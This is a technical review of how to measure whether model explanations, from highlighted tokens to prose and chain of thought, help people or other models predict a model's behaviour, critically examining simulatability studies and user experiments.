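quality = accuracy(input + explanation → correct label) − accuracy(input → correct label)

The target was changed from the model's output to the dataset's correct label because the experiments added noise to a model until its outputs were often too garbled to simulate. Human explanations scored 7.8 points on e-SNLI and 21.3 on the first version of CoS-E. Explanations from a model that produced the label and the reason together scored −0.9 and −6.2.

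The explanations may have been good despite these negative scores. If a classifier wrongly labels a review negative, an accurate explanation of that mistake leads the predictor away from the correct label and lowers the score. As Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge, the score depends on both the quality of the explanations and the accuracy of the model that wrote them. Having the same model produce both formats wouldn't fully solve this, because the format that explained mistakes more clearly would lose more points for them. The score can be calculated for highlighted words, but it is poorly suited to comparing how much each format reveals about a model.

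### Withholding the explanation at test time

Pruthi and colleagues show explanations to the student model only during training, so they don't have to decide which ones give away the answer. This works for both natural-language and highlighted-token explanations, provided the student can learn from each.

The drawback is that a good explanation gets no credit if the student fails to apply it to new inputs. This is especially a problem for human students, who cannot study thousands of examples. In Hase and Bansal's user tests, people learned from only 16 or 32 examples, and the differences between explanation methods were not statistically significant.

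A language model can serve as the student without any training. In *ALMANACS*, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions on topics such as hiring and moral dilemmas, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 ten questions with another model's answers and explanations. GPT-4 then predicted that model's answer to a similar question without seeing the explanation for that answer. The questions came from templates, and the test questions included phrases that did not appear in the examples, so GPT-4 could not succeed just by interpolating between familiar cases. The researchers presented highlights as lists of the 25 highest-scoring tokens.

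To find out whether GPT-4 could apply explanations to new cases, Mills and colleagues had it predict the output of a simple five-variable formula instead of a language model. GPT-4's average error, measured by KL divergence, was 0.54 without explanations, 0.30 with a vague description of how each variable affected the answer, and 0.16 with the formula's actual weights. GPT-4 could evidently generalise from these explanations, which described the formula's overall behaviour. When it had to predict the answers of real language models, using explanations of individual answers, none of the four kinds of explanation tested reliably improved its predictions. Those explanations may have been uninformative, or informative only about the questions they came with. A test that withholds explanations cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

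### Asking about a different input

With a counterfactual question, the student sees an explanation at test time but is asked about a related input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023, not the group behind REV) gives the example of a model that answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" as well. Because the test asks about penguins, it still works even if the explanation gives away the answer about eagles.

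In their experiments, language models wrote six or ten related questions for each explanation. Human annotators, or GPT-4 in their place on one of the two tasks, then decided whether the explanation implied an answer to each question. They could use common sense to fill in missing facts, such as that pigs are omnivores. Chen and colleagues discarded questions to which the explanation implied no answer. For the remaining set C*, they calculated two scores:

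precision = (1/|C*|) Σ_{x′∈C*} 1[ h(x′) = o(x′) ]

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions in C*

Precision is the fraction of the reader's inferred answers, h(x′), that match the model's actual answers, o(x′). If an explanation implies answers to six of ten questions and the model gives five of those answers, precision is 5/6. Generality is higher when the six questions differ more from one another, because the explanation then covers a wider range of cases.

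On questions that take several facts to answer, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%, depending on whether it explained before or after answering. In one failure, it said a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because pork is not commonly eaten there, but then said pork belly would not be hard to find. Precision had almost no correlation (0.012) with human ratings of plausibility.

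These precision scores don't show how much the explanations helped, because Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well readers could predict the answers without them. Even without an explanation, a reader might correctly expect GPT-4 to get most questions right. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) collected predictions from people and language models before and after showing them a model's explanations.

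Chen and colleagues' version is hard to apply to highlights. A highlight on "eagles" and "fly" implies nothing about penguins, so annotators would discard nearly every question. The two formats would also be tested on different questions, because the language models wrote the questions to suit each explanation.

### Normalised simulatability gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing baseline. Their predictor always sees the original question, the model's answer to it and the counterfactual question. It predicts the model's answer to the counterfactual question once without the explanation and once with it. Since the original answer is available both times, an explanation that merely restates it provides no new information. The normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the gain as a share of the largest possible improvement:

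NSG = (Acc_with − Acc_without) / (1 − Acc_without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 84%, the gain is 4 points out of a possible 20, so NSG is 0.2. Raising accuracy from 60% to 68% gives the same score. A negative score means explanations made the predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. They turned entries from seven datasets into short descriptions with a yes-or-no question or a choice between two actions. The questions included whether a patient had heart disease and whether an employee would soon leave. In six of the datasets, the counterfactual question came from another real entry that differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. The seventh consists of moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit, and its pairs differed in the characters involved. Five language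 models served as predictors, and the main results are averages across them.

Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or an NSG of 11% to 37%. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, had the lowest NSG, but among the proprietary models NSG had no clear relation to size. Scores also varied by dataset, from 6% on the moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. The average can hide harmful explanations, such as those of Gemma 3 12B on the moral dilemmas, which had an NSG of −30%.

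Mayne and colleagues classed between 5% and 15% of explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, its answer was to swerve. The 5% to 15% figure may overstate how often explanations mislead, because the definition includes cases where all five predictors were already wrong before reading the explanation. Some models also give inconsistent answers to the same question, which no explanation of a single answer could fully predict.

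An explanation could improve predictions without revealing anything specific to the model, for example by identifying the medically relevant facts. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows average NSG for the three strongest models in each family.

| Model explained | Its own explanations | Explanations from other families |
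|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 points higher than those from outside models in all five families. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But the difference is small, and explanations from outside models achieved 88% to 95% of the score even though those models were given only the question and the answer. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from a sensible account of why anyone would give that answer.

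Part of the gain also comes from correcting a bias in the predictors. Without explanations, they expected the model to change its answer in 17% to 39% of the cases where it did not, compared with 12% to 20% with explanations. Stronger predictors had less of this bias and gained less. GPT-5 mini improved from 77.9% to 83.2%, an NSG of 24%, while Qwen 3 32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 34%. The score still depended on the predictor after normalising by the possible improvement, so a comparison between explanation formats would need the same predictors for both.

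The choice of counterfactual questions also affects the result. For Qwen 3 32B, NSG fell steadily as the questions moved further from the original. Distant questions can also test knowledge that the explanation does not cover. Mayne and colleagues cite an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. Predicting whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill requires knowing what weight it would give for a dollar bill. But if the questions are too close to the original, they test only a small part of the model's behaviour.

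NSG suits highlights better than Chen and colleagues' precision score does, because the predictor answers every question, so none are discarded, and the choice of questions doesn't depend on the explanation. An experimenter could highlight "between 40 and 50 years old" in the description of a heart patient, ask about an older patient, and apply the formula unchanged. The highlight would show that age mattered, but not whether being older makes the diagnosis more likely, which a sentence could state directly. A predictor that knows some medicine might correctly guess the direction of the effect, and the highlight would then get credit for knowledge the predictor already had. The baseline doesn't remove this credit, because without the highlight the predictor wouldn't know that age was the feature to consider.

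## What happened when both formats were put to the same test?

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), Hong and Roth tested highlights and models' own explanations with the same questions, judge and scores. They first turned the highlights into English sentences, a step called verbalisation. They then measured the simulatability gain on counterfactual questions, which here were other questions about the same passage.

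### Six explanations of one answer

The questions came from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset built on Wikipedia passages. Some of its questions look answerable from the passage but aren't. Hong and Roth made 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair drawn at random from the questions about one passage. In one pair about the Islamic State, the first question asks what the group proclaimed itself in 2015, and the second asks what type of group it is. The first has no answer because the passage dates the proclamation to 2014.

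The teachers were three language models trained to follow instructions: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each answered both questions, replying "NA" when it found no answer. A judge, GPT-5-mini, then predicted the teacher's second answer, once without an explanation of the first answer and once with one. The gain is the rise in exact match, the percentage of predictions identical to the teacher's answer.

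The highlights came from MExGen, an attribution method that alters parts of the input and measures how the probability of the model's answer changes. It scores the sentences of the passage first, then the words within the highest-scoring sentence. Suppose the question is who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805, and the teacher answers "Arthur Woolf". One template includes only the most important token, "Arthur". A second includes the top sentence, which covers an invention Woolf made in 1804 as well as the 1805 patent. A third, the hybrid, includes both. Hong and Roth also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the highlighted sentence and token as one fluent sentence without adding facts. This produced the explanation that the model "appears to rely on the information that" Woolf patented the engine in 1805.

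The teachers wrote the other two kinds of explanation themselves. For an after-the-fact explanation, the teacher answered first, then justified the answer in one to three sentences. For a chain of thought, it reasoned step by step before answering. The two are very similar in the Woolf example, where both state that he patented the engine in 1805 and the chain of thought adds "not 1804".

The table shows exact-match gains in percentage points. The word counts are averages for Llama-3. The last column comes from a second judge, DeepSeek-R1, which Hong and Roth used only for Llama-3.

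| Explanation | Words | Llama-3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 | Llama-3, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top token | 10 | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Top sentence | 36 | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 3.9 |
| Hybrid | 45 | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 3.9 |
| Rewritten highlight | 31 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| After-the-fact explanation | 26 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Chain of thought | 31 | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 | 17.9 |

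Chain of thought helped most with every teacher and both judges. The gain from the top sentence is much less certain, since it fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points when the judge changed. The two judges made the same prediction on only 29% of the questions when given the top sentence, compared with 53% when given chain of thought. Even chain of thought usually didn't change whether a prediction was correct. For Llama-3, it corrected 332 of the 1,204 predictions and made 43 correct ones wrong.

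These results do not show that prose is better than highlights. Llama-3 wrote both the after-the-fact explanations and the chains of thought, yet their gains differ by 20.8 points, and the gain from the quoted sentence falls between them. Some of the teachers' explanations were empty or incomplete, which may have lowered their scores. The judge also received all six explanations as English sentences, so it never saw highlights as marks on a text. The experiment therefore compares the sources and wording of explanations more than their formats.

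Single tokens may have failed because they repeated part of an answer that the judge already had. "Arthur" is half of one answer, and in another printed example, the top token is "pseudo" and the teacher's answer is "pseudo-sciences". MExGen identifies the parts of the passage that make the answer probable, and these tend to include the words of the answer.

As a control, Hong and Roth replaced Llama-3's top sentences with random sentences from the passage. The gain fell from 16.9 to 4.5 points, which they take as evidence that the attribution method had selected informative sentences. But it is odd that random sentences helped at all if the judge could already read the whole passage.

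### Did the judge have the passage?

The judge probably did not see the passage. The formal definition of the judge's input in the main text includes the passage, but the prompts printed in the appendix have fields only for the two questions, the teacher's first answer and, in the second round, the explanation. According to the accompanying description, the judge "observes only" the questions and the answer in the first round.

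One of the printed examples fits this account. The second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The teacher answered "NA", and according to the chain of thought, the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263. Without the explanation, the judge predicted 1890, which would be a strange guess for a model that could see the passage.

If the judge did not have the passage, a quoted sentence could help by supplying text needed for the second question. That would explain why random sentences helped, and perhaps part of why the top sentence helped more. The top sentence will usually answer the first question, and SQuAD's unanswerable questions imitate answerable ones, so the second question may often concern the same sentence. A sentence chosen for its relevance to the first question, without reference to the teacher, might have helped as much.

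The missing passage also changes the message lengths. The passage about the Islamic State has five sentences, so pointing to one of them takes 2.3 bits if the receiver has the text. For a judge without the text, every word of the quotation is new information. The quoted sentences average about 29 words, which would take at least 116 bits at the 4 bits per token assumed earlier for this case.

Quoting three sentences of the passage instead of one raised the average gain across the three teachers from 13.8 points to 16.9. For Mistral, the gain rose from 9.9 to 16.4, 2 points below the gain from chain of thought. Longer highlights may reveal more about the teacher, but they also supply more of the passage. Either way, chain of thought's lead over highlights depends on how many sentences the experimenter allows.

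However, missing text cannot explain the whole ranking. The hybrid contains the entire top sentence plus one word, yet it gained only 8.9 points for Llama-3, compared with 16.9 for the sentence alone. Perhaps singling out "Arthur" drew the judge back to the first answer. The number of words doesn't explain the ranking either. Rewritten highlights and chains of thought both average 31 words for Llama-3, but the highlights gained 1.7 points and the chains of thought gained 24.0. Hong and Roth did not equalise the information in their explanations.

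They conclude from the low scores of rewritten highlights that fluency does not make an explanation more useful. This is plausible, but the rewriting changed the content as well as the style. In the Woolf example, GPT-4o-mini left out the invention of 1804, so a judge could answer a question about it from the quotation but not from the rewritten version. GPT-4o-mini also received the top token along with the sentence, so its output is better compared with the hybrid's 8.9 points than with the sentence's 16.9.

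In a second printed example, an explanation made the prediction worse. The question was who was thought to have killed Tugh Temür, and the teacher answered "El Temür". The judge predicted this correctly without an explanation. According to the chain of thought, Kusala had died after a banquet with Tugh Temür, supposedly poisoned by El Temür. Given this explanation, the judge changed its prediction to "NA", which is probably the right answer to the question, since the victim described was Kusala. The explanation apparently helped the judge interpret the passage correctly, so it no longer predicted the teacher's mistaken answer.

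In both examples, the chain of thought directly discusses the subject of the second question, presumably because the first question was about the same thing. Asking about a different input prevents leakage only if the explanation of the first answer doesn't also contain the second answer, which isn't guaranteed when both questions are about the same passage.

### Borrowed chains of thought

Hong and Roth also gave the judge one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict another model's answer. If a chain of thought helps because it reveals how the model that wrote it decides, it should help much less in predicting a different model's answer. The table shows the gains in exact match.

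| Teacher to predict | Llama-3's chain of thought | Mistral's | Qwen2.5's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 24.0 | 19.0 | 22.8 |
| Mistral | 16.3 | 18.4 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 20.1 | 21.8 | 22.3 |

Each teacher's own chain of thought did best, but those from other models came within 0.4 to 5.0 points and achieved 79% to 98% of its gain. On F1, which gives credit for partly matching answers, Mistral's reasoning predicted Qwen2.5 slightly better than Qwen2.5's own did, gaining 24.9 points compared with 24.0. Hong and Roth conclude that the benefit comes mostly from information about the task and less from information about the particular model.

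As evidence that part of the benefit is model-specific, the paper notes that Llama-3's chains of thought gained 24.0 points with Llama-3 as the teacher and an average of 18.2 with the other two models as teachers. That comparison also reflects differences between the teachers, since Mistral had smaller gains whoever wrote the reasoning. By the same method, Mistral's chains of thought would seem to reveal more about Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 than about Mistral. Comparing gains within a row of the table avoids this problem because each row has a single teacher.

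Even the differences within a row may overstate a model's self-knowledge. Unlike Mayne and colleagues, Hong and Roth do not describe matching the swapped explanations by answer, so some of the swapped chains of thought may support an answer that the teacher didn't give. In both studies, though, explanations from outside models provide most of the benefit.

Mills and colleagues foresaw this difficulty in 2023. They argued that if a model usually answers calculus questions correctly, a calculus lesson will help someone predict its answers, even though the lesson contains nothing about the model. They therefore restricted their ALMANACS benchmark to questions without objective answers. SQuAD is the kind of dataset they were trying to avoid, because anyone who can find the answer in the passage can usually predict a competent model's answer.

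A borrowed chain of thought can help in more than one way. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) gave a model longer and longer beginnings of another model's reasoning. When the model had to answer immediately, its success on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, came largely from reasoning that already contained the answer. When it could continue reasoning, incomplete chains of thought also helped by guiding its own work. Success also depended on the receiving model's competence. A judge could benefit in any of these ways without learning anything about how the teacher decides.

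One way to separate these effects would be to count the teacher's mistakes on their own. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) already classifies transfers by whether the reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse, and by whether two wrong answers were the same. For simulation, the revealing cases are those where an explanation leads the judge to the teacher's wrong answer.

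### Training a student on the explanations

Hong and Roth also ran a version of Pruthi and colleagues' learning-based evaluation. Their student, Qwen2.5-3B, was smaller than any of the teachers. Every student had to produce an answer and an explanation, but the training loss differed:

L = L_ans + λ L_exp

L_ans is the negative log probability of the words in the teacher's answer, and L_exp is the same quantity for the words in the explanation. The control student had λ = 0, so it learned only from the answers. The other student had a positive λ, so it also learned to reproduce the explanations. Both then answered the second question in each pair, when they could see the passage but not the teacher's explanation.

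This resembles the multitask procedure for highlights, except that the student learns to write text instead of reproducing a mask. Its practical advantage is that every kind of explanation can go through the same training. It also removes the main flaw of the judge experiment, because the students had the passage, so a quotation could not give them information they lacked.

The table shows the gain in exact match over the control student.

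| Explanation | Llama-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Top token | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Top sentence | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Hybrid | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Rewritten highlight | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| After-the-fact explanation | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Chain of thought | 15.3 | 3.3 |

With Qwen2.5 as the teacher, the three templates gained 0.0 to 0.2 points. The verbalised highlights did not noticeably help any student, although the top sentence had raised the judge's score by 10 to 17 points. One would expect this if the judge had benefited mainly from seeing part of the passage.

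It could also mean that the students learned badly from verbalised highlights. The student has to write a fixed phrase and copy a sentence from the passage, which may teach it little about choosing an answer. Pruthi and colleagues got their best results from highlights by guiding the student's attention, which this experiment did not do. For the hybrid template and Qwen2.5, the gain was exactly zero on both exact match and F1, which suggests that the additional training hardly affected the answers. The weight λ may have been too low, or the task too easy. The near-zero gains are therefore weak evidence that highlights contain nothing worth learning.

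The gain from chain of thought depended heavily on the teacher. It was 15.3 points for Llama-3 but only 3.3 for Mistral, where after-the-fact explanations did slightly better. Hong and Roth argue that leaked answers alone are unlikely to explain these gains. This is reasonable, since the students saw no explanations at test time. But practice in step-by-step reasoning could also have improved the students' reading comprehension, which would raise their agreement with a competent teacher. Training a student on another model's chains of thought would help distinguish this from learning about the teacher, but Hong and Roth report this control only for the judge.

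They also checked whether the judge and the students ranked the gains in the same order. The agreement was strongest for chain of thought and weak or negative for the templates. Each correlation uses only six numbers, from three teachers and two scores, so the correlations add little evidence beyond the tables. The results also come from a single student model, whereas Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over several.

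### Two tests in which neither format helped much

The ALMANACS experiment by Mills and colleagues had already tested both formats the same way and found that neither had an advantage. Without explanations, GPT-4's average errors in predicting the behavior of two language models were 0.10 and 0.08. With the models' own prose explanations, the errors were both 0.10, and with lists of highlighted tokens, they ranged from 0.08 to 0.10.

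*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, from September 2026, reached a similar result with text classifiers. Four language models played the student. Each saw 20 texts with a classifier's predictions, then predicted the classifier's output on 20 new texts. The first 20 came with LIME's word scores, with prose explanations, or with neither. One of the four models improved by a statistically significant amount with LIME's scores, and none did with prose. The weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, did significantly worse with either format than with neither.

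That experiment was not a fair test of self-explanations, because a separate small language model wrote the prose. That model could describe why a text might belong to a class but had no access to how the classifier had decided. The simulators also relied heavily on their own judgement. On film reviews, they gave the correct label more than 90% of the time without seeing any examples, but matched the classifier, which had misclassified half of the reviews, only about half of the time. Telling them to imitate the classifier even when they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores.

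The predictors in these two studies saw the full text of each test item but no explanation of it. Under those conditions, neither prose nor highlights produced gains close to the 17 and 24 points that Hong and Roth's judge got for Llama-3.

### What verbalisation keeps, adds and loses

Any test that describes highlights to a judge in words also tests how the highlights were put into words. Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022) examined this step separately in *Saliency Map Verbalization*. They used integrated gradients to score the input tokens of BERT classifiers for film reviews and news articles, then turned the scores into sentences with either templates or GPT-3.5.

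They measure how much of a highlight survives by its coverage:

coverage = Σ |v_i| / ‖S‖

The numerator is the sum of the absolute values of the scores for the tokens that the sentence mentions, and ‖S‖ is the same sum for the whole input. Suppose ‖S‖ is 10 for the 200 tokens in our film review. A sentence that mentions "tedious" (1.5), "wooden" (1.0) and "unfortunately" (0.5) then has a coverage of 0.3. It leaves out the other 70% of the attribution, as well as the differences between the three scores unless it states them. Feldhus and colleagues did not aim for full coverage, because a sentence that listed every token and score would overwhelm its reader.

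A template keeps the selected words exactly as they are. The templates in this study favoured longer phrases because they are easier to read than scattered tokens, even though this lowered coverage. GPT-3.5 received each word with its score in brackets and had more freedom. It added associations, such as remarking that certain words go with positive emotions, to 47.5% of its sentences about film reviews and 90% of those about news. It also summarised the text or the decision in 10% of cases for film reviews and 27.5% for news. These additions come from GPT-3.5's own knowledge, and the classifier may not have used anything like them.

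GPT-3.5 also left out some of the highest-scoring tokens, particularly function words such as "the". An attribution method is especially useful for identifying such tokens because people don't expect them to matter. GPT-3.5 also made plain mistakes, such as replacing "good premise" with "bad premise" in one film review and describing two of the lowest-scoring words in a news article as important.

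To see how much these changes mattered, Feldhus and colleagues trained a T5 model to recover the classifier's label from the verbalisation alone. It was right for 94.3% of film reviews and 91.9% of news articles with the template sentences, but only 81.3% and 69.2% with GPT-3.5's. A verbalisation can score well on this test by leaking the label, and part of the drop may have occurred because the researchers removed label words such as "business" from GPT-3.5's sentences. Still, the drop is in the same direction as Hong and Roth's result for rewritten highlights. People found GPT-3.5's wording easier to understand, however.

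Choosing a verbalisation thus involves a trade-off. Templates preserve the highlight but produce stilted prose, so they are poor examples of natural-language explanations. A language model writes better prose, but the score then depends partly on what that model added or dropped. Feldhus and colleagues left models' free-text explanations out of their study because these had no attribution scores behind them and so were "not trivially comparable".

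### Turning prose into a highlight

The opposite conversion, which marks the input words that a prose explanation mentions, would probably lose information too, as Pruthi and colleagues' flattened phrase pairs suggest.

*LITEX* (2025) shows that keeping only the highlights from natural-language inference explanations can lose the annotators' reasons. It sorts the reasons in e-SNLI's written explanations into eight categories, such as word meaning, factual knowledge and the absence of a detail from the premise. Of 1,002 items with three explanations each, 61% had reasons from more than one category, even though the annotators agreed on the label. In one item, two annotators both highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top", but one wrote that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. A student that received only the highlights could not tell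 these reasons apart, although they would lead to different predictions about a sweatshirt and a tank top in Florida.

Converting prose into highlights would also lose much more information from some kinds of explanation than from others. When annotators explained that the premise did not mention something, they highlighted very little of it, because the missing detail was not there to mark. Those who relied on general knowledge also marked only short stretches of text.

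The reason is also hard to reconstruct afterwards. In another experiment, language models wrote explanations for given items and labels, sometimes after choosing words to highlight and sometimes with the list of categories as a guide. Highlights didn't bring GPT-4o's explanations closer to human ones. They scored 0.554 for similarity in meaning with highlights and 0.556 with no guidance, while the categories raised the score to as much as 0.608. Llama-3.3-70B scored lower with highlights (0.367) than without them (0.466), though poor choices of words to highlight may have contributed.

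Highlighting would also lose the explanation for the question about the Office of Eastern Medicine. The chain of thought helped the judge because it included the statement that the passage does not mention this office. Marking the words it shares with the passage would leave "Office", "Western Medicine" and "1263", which look like evidence for an answer even though the teacher declined to give one.

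## Do people learn more about a model from one format than from the other?

Most of the comparisons so far used models as students. The experiments with people measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: how well people can predict the model (simulatability), how good their decisions are, and how much they trust the model. Suppose someone reads explanations of the film-review classifier and notices that it reacts strongly to "unfortunately". They can now predict that it will label a glowing review negative if the review starts with "Unfortunately, I had to wait a year to see this." They may also make a better decision by ignoring the classifier's label for that review, and they may trust the classifier less. An explanation doesn't always affect all three outcomes, since a persuasive sentence can raise trust without helping anyone predict the model.

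### How to test whether people can predict a model

Hase and Bansal, in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed two prediction tests and ran them with 32 undergraduates. In the forward test, participants studied 16 inputs with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the first 16 again, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions on the same new inputs. They never saw explanations of the new inputs. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input. They predicted the output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original and then with one.

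The model was wrong on half of the inputs, as in Pruthi and colleagues' crowdworker study. Everyone had to answer every item, because optional answers would favour explanations that apply to only a few cases.

Participants predicted the classifier's output on short film-review excerpts 62.7% of the time without explanations, and none of the five explanation methods raised that figure significantly. LIME's word scores added 1.0 point, with a margin of error of 9.6 points, so the test could have missed a sizeable effect. On tables of personal data, LIME added 11.3 points. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because participants saw the examples or questions a second time when they got the explanations. A control group that repeated the task without explanations would have shown how much practice contributed.

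None of the five methods produced prose reasons, but one failure shows that a highlight can leave out what the model does when the highlighted word is missing. The classifier labelled a sentence about "a bittersweet film" positive, and one method gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that label. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The explanation did not cover sentences without "bittersweet", so participants could not tell from it that the label would become negative.

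### The same scores as colours and as sentences

The closest comparison of formats is a user study by Feldhus and colleagues, who presented the same attribution scores in three ways: a coloured heatmap, a template sentence and a sentence written by GPT-3.5. For film reviews, they also tested highlights from a separate extraction method. Ten people with a background in computational linguistics read each text with one of these explanations, predicted the classifier's label and rated the explanation's helpfulness from 1 to 7.

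| Explanation | Film reviews: all | Film reviews: classifier wrong | News: all | News: classifier wrong | Helpfulness, film reviews | Helpfulness, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 90.8% | 74.5% | 79.8% | 70.2% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Extracted words | 85.9% | 58.4% | not tested | not tested | 4.2 | not tested |
| Template sentence | 87.5% | 63.9% | 79.5% | 69.4% | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| GPT-3.5 sentence | 94.1% | 84.7% | 77.6% | 64.5% | 5.8 | 5.6 |

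GPT-3.5's sentences gave the highest accuracy on film reviews and the lowest on news, but participants rated them the most helpful on both. The template sentences did slightly worse than the heatmap on film reviews and about the same on news, so putting the scores into words did not by itself improve predictions.

GPT-3.5's advantage on film reviews may have come from leakage. Feldhus and colleagues removed the predicted label and similar words from its sentences, but GPT-3.5 still commented that the prediction looked doubtful for 55% of the classifier's mistakes on film reviews and 23% of those on news. Film reviews had only two labels, so a reader who saw such a comment and found the review negative could infer that the classifier had called it positive. News articles had four possible topics, so the same comment would still leave three to choose from.

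The study also had no condition without explanations, and participants could read the texts, so the table does not show how much any format helped. Each person saw 340 explanations of at most 200 texts, so they must have seen some texts more than once and may have remembered their earlier answers. Finally, participants had an explanation for every item they predicted, so the study measured how well they could infer a label from an explanation, not what they had learned about the classifier that they could apply to new texts.

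### Deciding correctly

In other experiments, people completed a task with a model's help. For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 crowdworkers to judge the sentiment of beer and book reviews or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the model was about as accurate as people working alone. Participants who had the model's help saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and one or two sentences of prose for the logic questions.

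Neither format significantly improved decisions compared with showing the model's confidence alone. On beer reviews, for example, people were 89% accurate with confidence and 88% accurate with highlights added. When the model was wrong, explanations of its recommendation lowered accuracy on both the beer reviews and the logic questions, because people became more likely to accept its wrong answers. These results don't show which format is better, since each was used on a different task. Bansal and colleagues used prose for the logic questions because highlighted words might not show that two statements contradict each other. One of the researchers wrote the prose explanations with the help of a test-preparation book, so they contained no information about how the model had chosen its answers.

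These results are typical. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions. About half of the studies included explanations, which overall did not significantly improve the quality of decisions.

González, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, did find a benefit. They asked 525 crowdworkers to accept or reject a system's answers to factual questions. Half of the answers were wrong. In the spoken version, a voice read out the Wikipedia sentence containing the answer or a summary the researchers had written from the surrounding passage. Both lasted about 15 seconds and came with the article's title and the system's confidence.

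Workers made the right choice 75.6% of the time with the quoted sentence and 71.3% with the summary, compared with 68.1% when they heard only the answer and the confidence. The improvement over hearing only the answer and confidence was significant for the quotation but not for the summary. González and colleagues suggest that the summary packed too much information into the same time. Workers also described the summary as long more often than they did the quotation.

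This is the best-controlled comparison of input text with newly written prose, but it gives little evidence about whether people learn how a model works. The quotation helped people check an answer by giving them facts they might not know. A highlight in a film review can't do this, because the reader already has the whole review. González and colleagues think this may be why explanations helped in their study and not in studies of sentiment classification. They tested the summary only in speech, so the result might not hold on a screen.

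In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight factual claims each, along with a language model's verdict on each claim, its certainty and two evidence documents that they could open. One group also got a prose explanation of the verdict, and another got an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. Instead of an explanation, the third group got a sentence repeating the verdict and the certainty. The researchers edited the two kinds of explanation for each claim to similar lengths. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

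In the group without prose explanations, 83% of participants opened every evidence document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. Participants apparently read the prose in place of some of the evidence, but this made their decisions neither better nor worse. If using a correct verdict and questioning a wrong one both count as the right choice, the reported rates imply that all three groups chose correctly between 68% and 70% of the time. Since everyone could open the documents, the experiment does not show how well people would have decided with prose alone.

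### Trusting the model

Prose has a clearer advantage when researchers ask people for their impressions. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed and colleagues had 166 participants compare highlights with prose explanations written by a language model for fake-review detection. Participants preferred the prose for understandability, satisfaction, trust and persuasiveness.

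The researchers designed the prose to match how people think about fake reviews. They interviewed ten people about the signs they look for, such as details of personal experience and a coherent story, and prompted the language model to refer to these signs. The classifier may not have used any of them. Naveed and colleagues do not present the study as a like-for-like comparison, and they did not test whether participants could predict the classifier's decisions.

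In the other studies, too, people's preferences did not match their performance. At least 80% of the workers in González and colleagues' study found the responses helpful in every condition that included confidence or an explanation, although accuracy varied by several points. Participants in Warren and colleagues' study rated explanations of the verdict as more useful than the bare restatement, but they did not trust the system more or make better decisions.

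People who trusted that system more also tended to use its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less (−0.29), but these correlations don't show whether the trust or the usage came first. The paper also reports a correlation between trust and acceptance of the model's verdicts that is 0.43 overall but negative in each of the three groups. Average trust and acceptance hardly differed between the groups, so at least one of these signs is probably wrong.

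In Hong and Roth's January 2026 study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without and then with GPT-4's prose explanation. With the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700.

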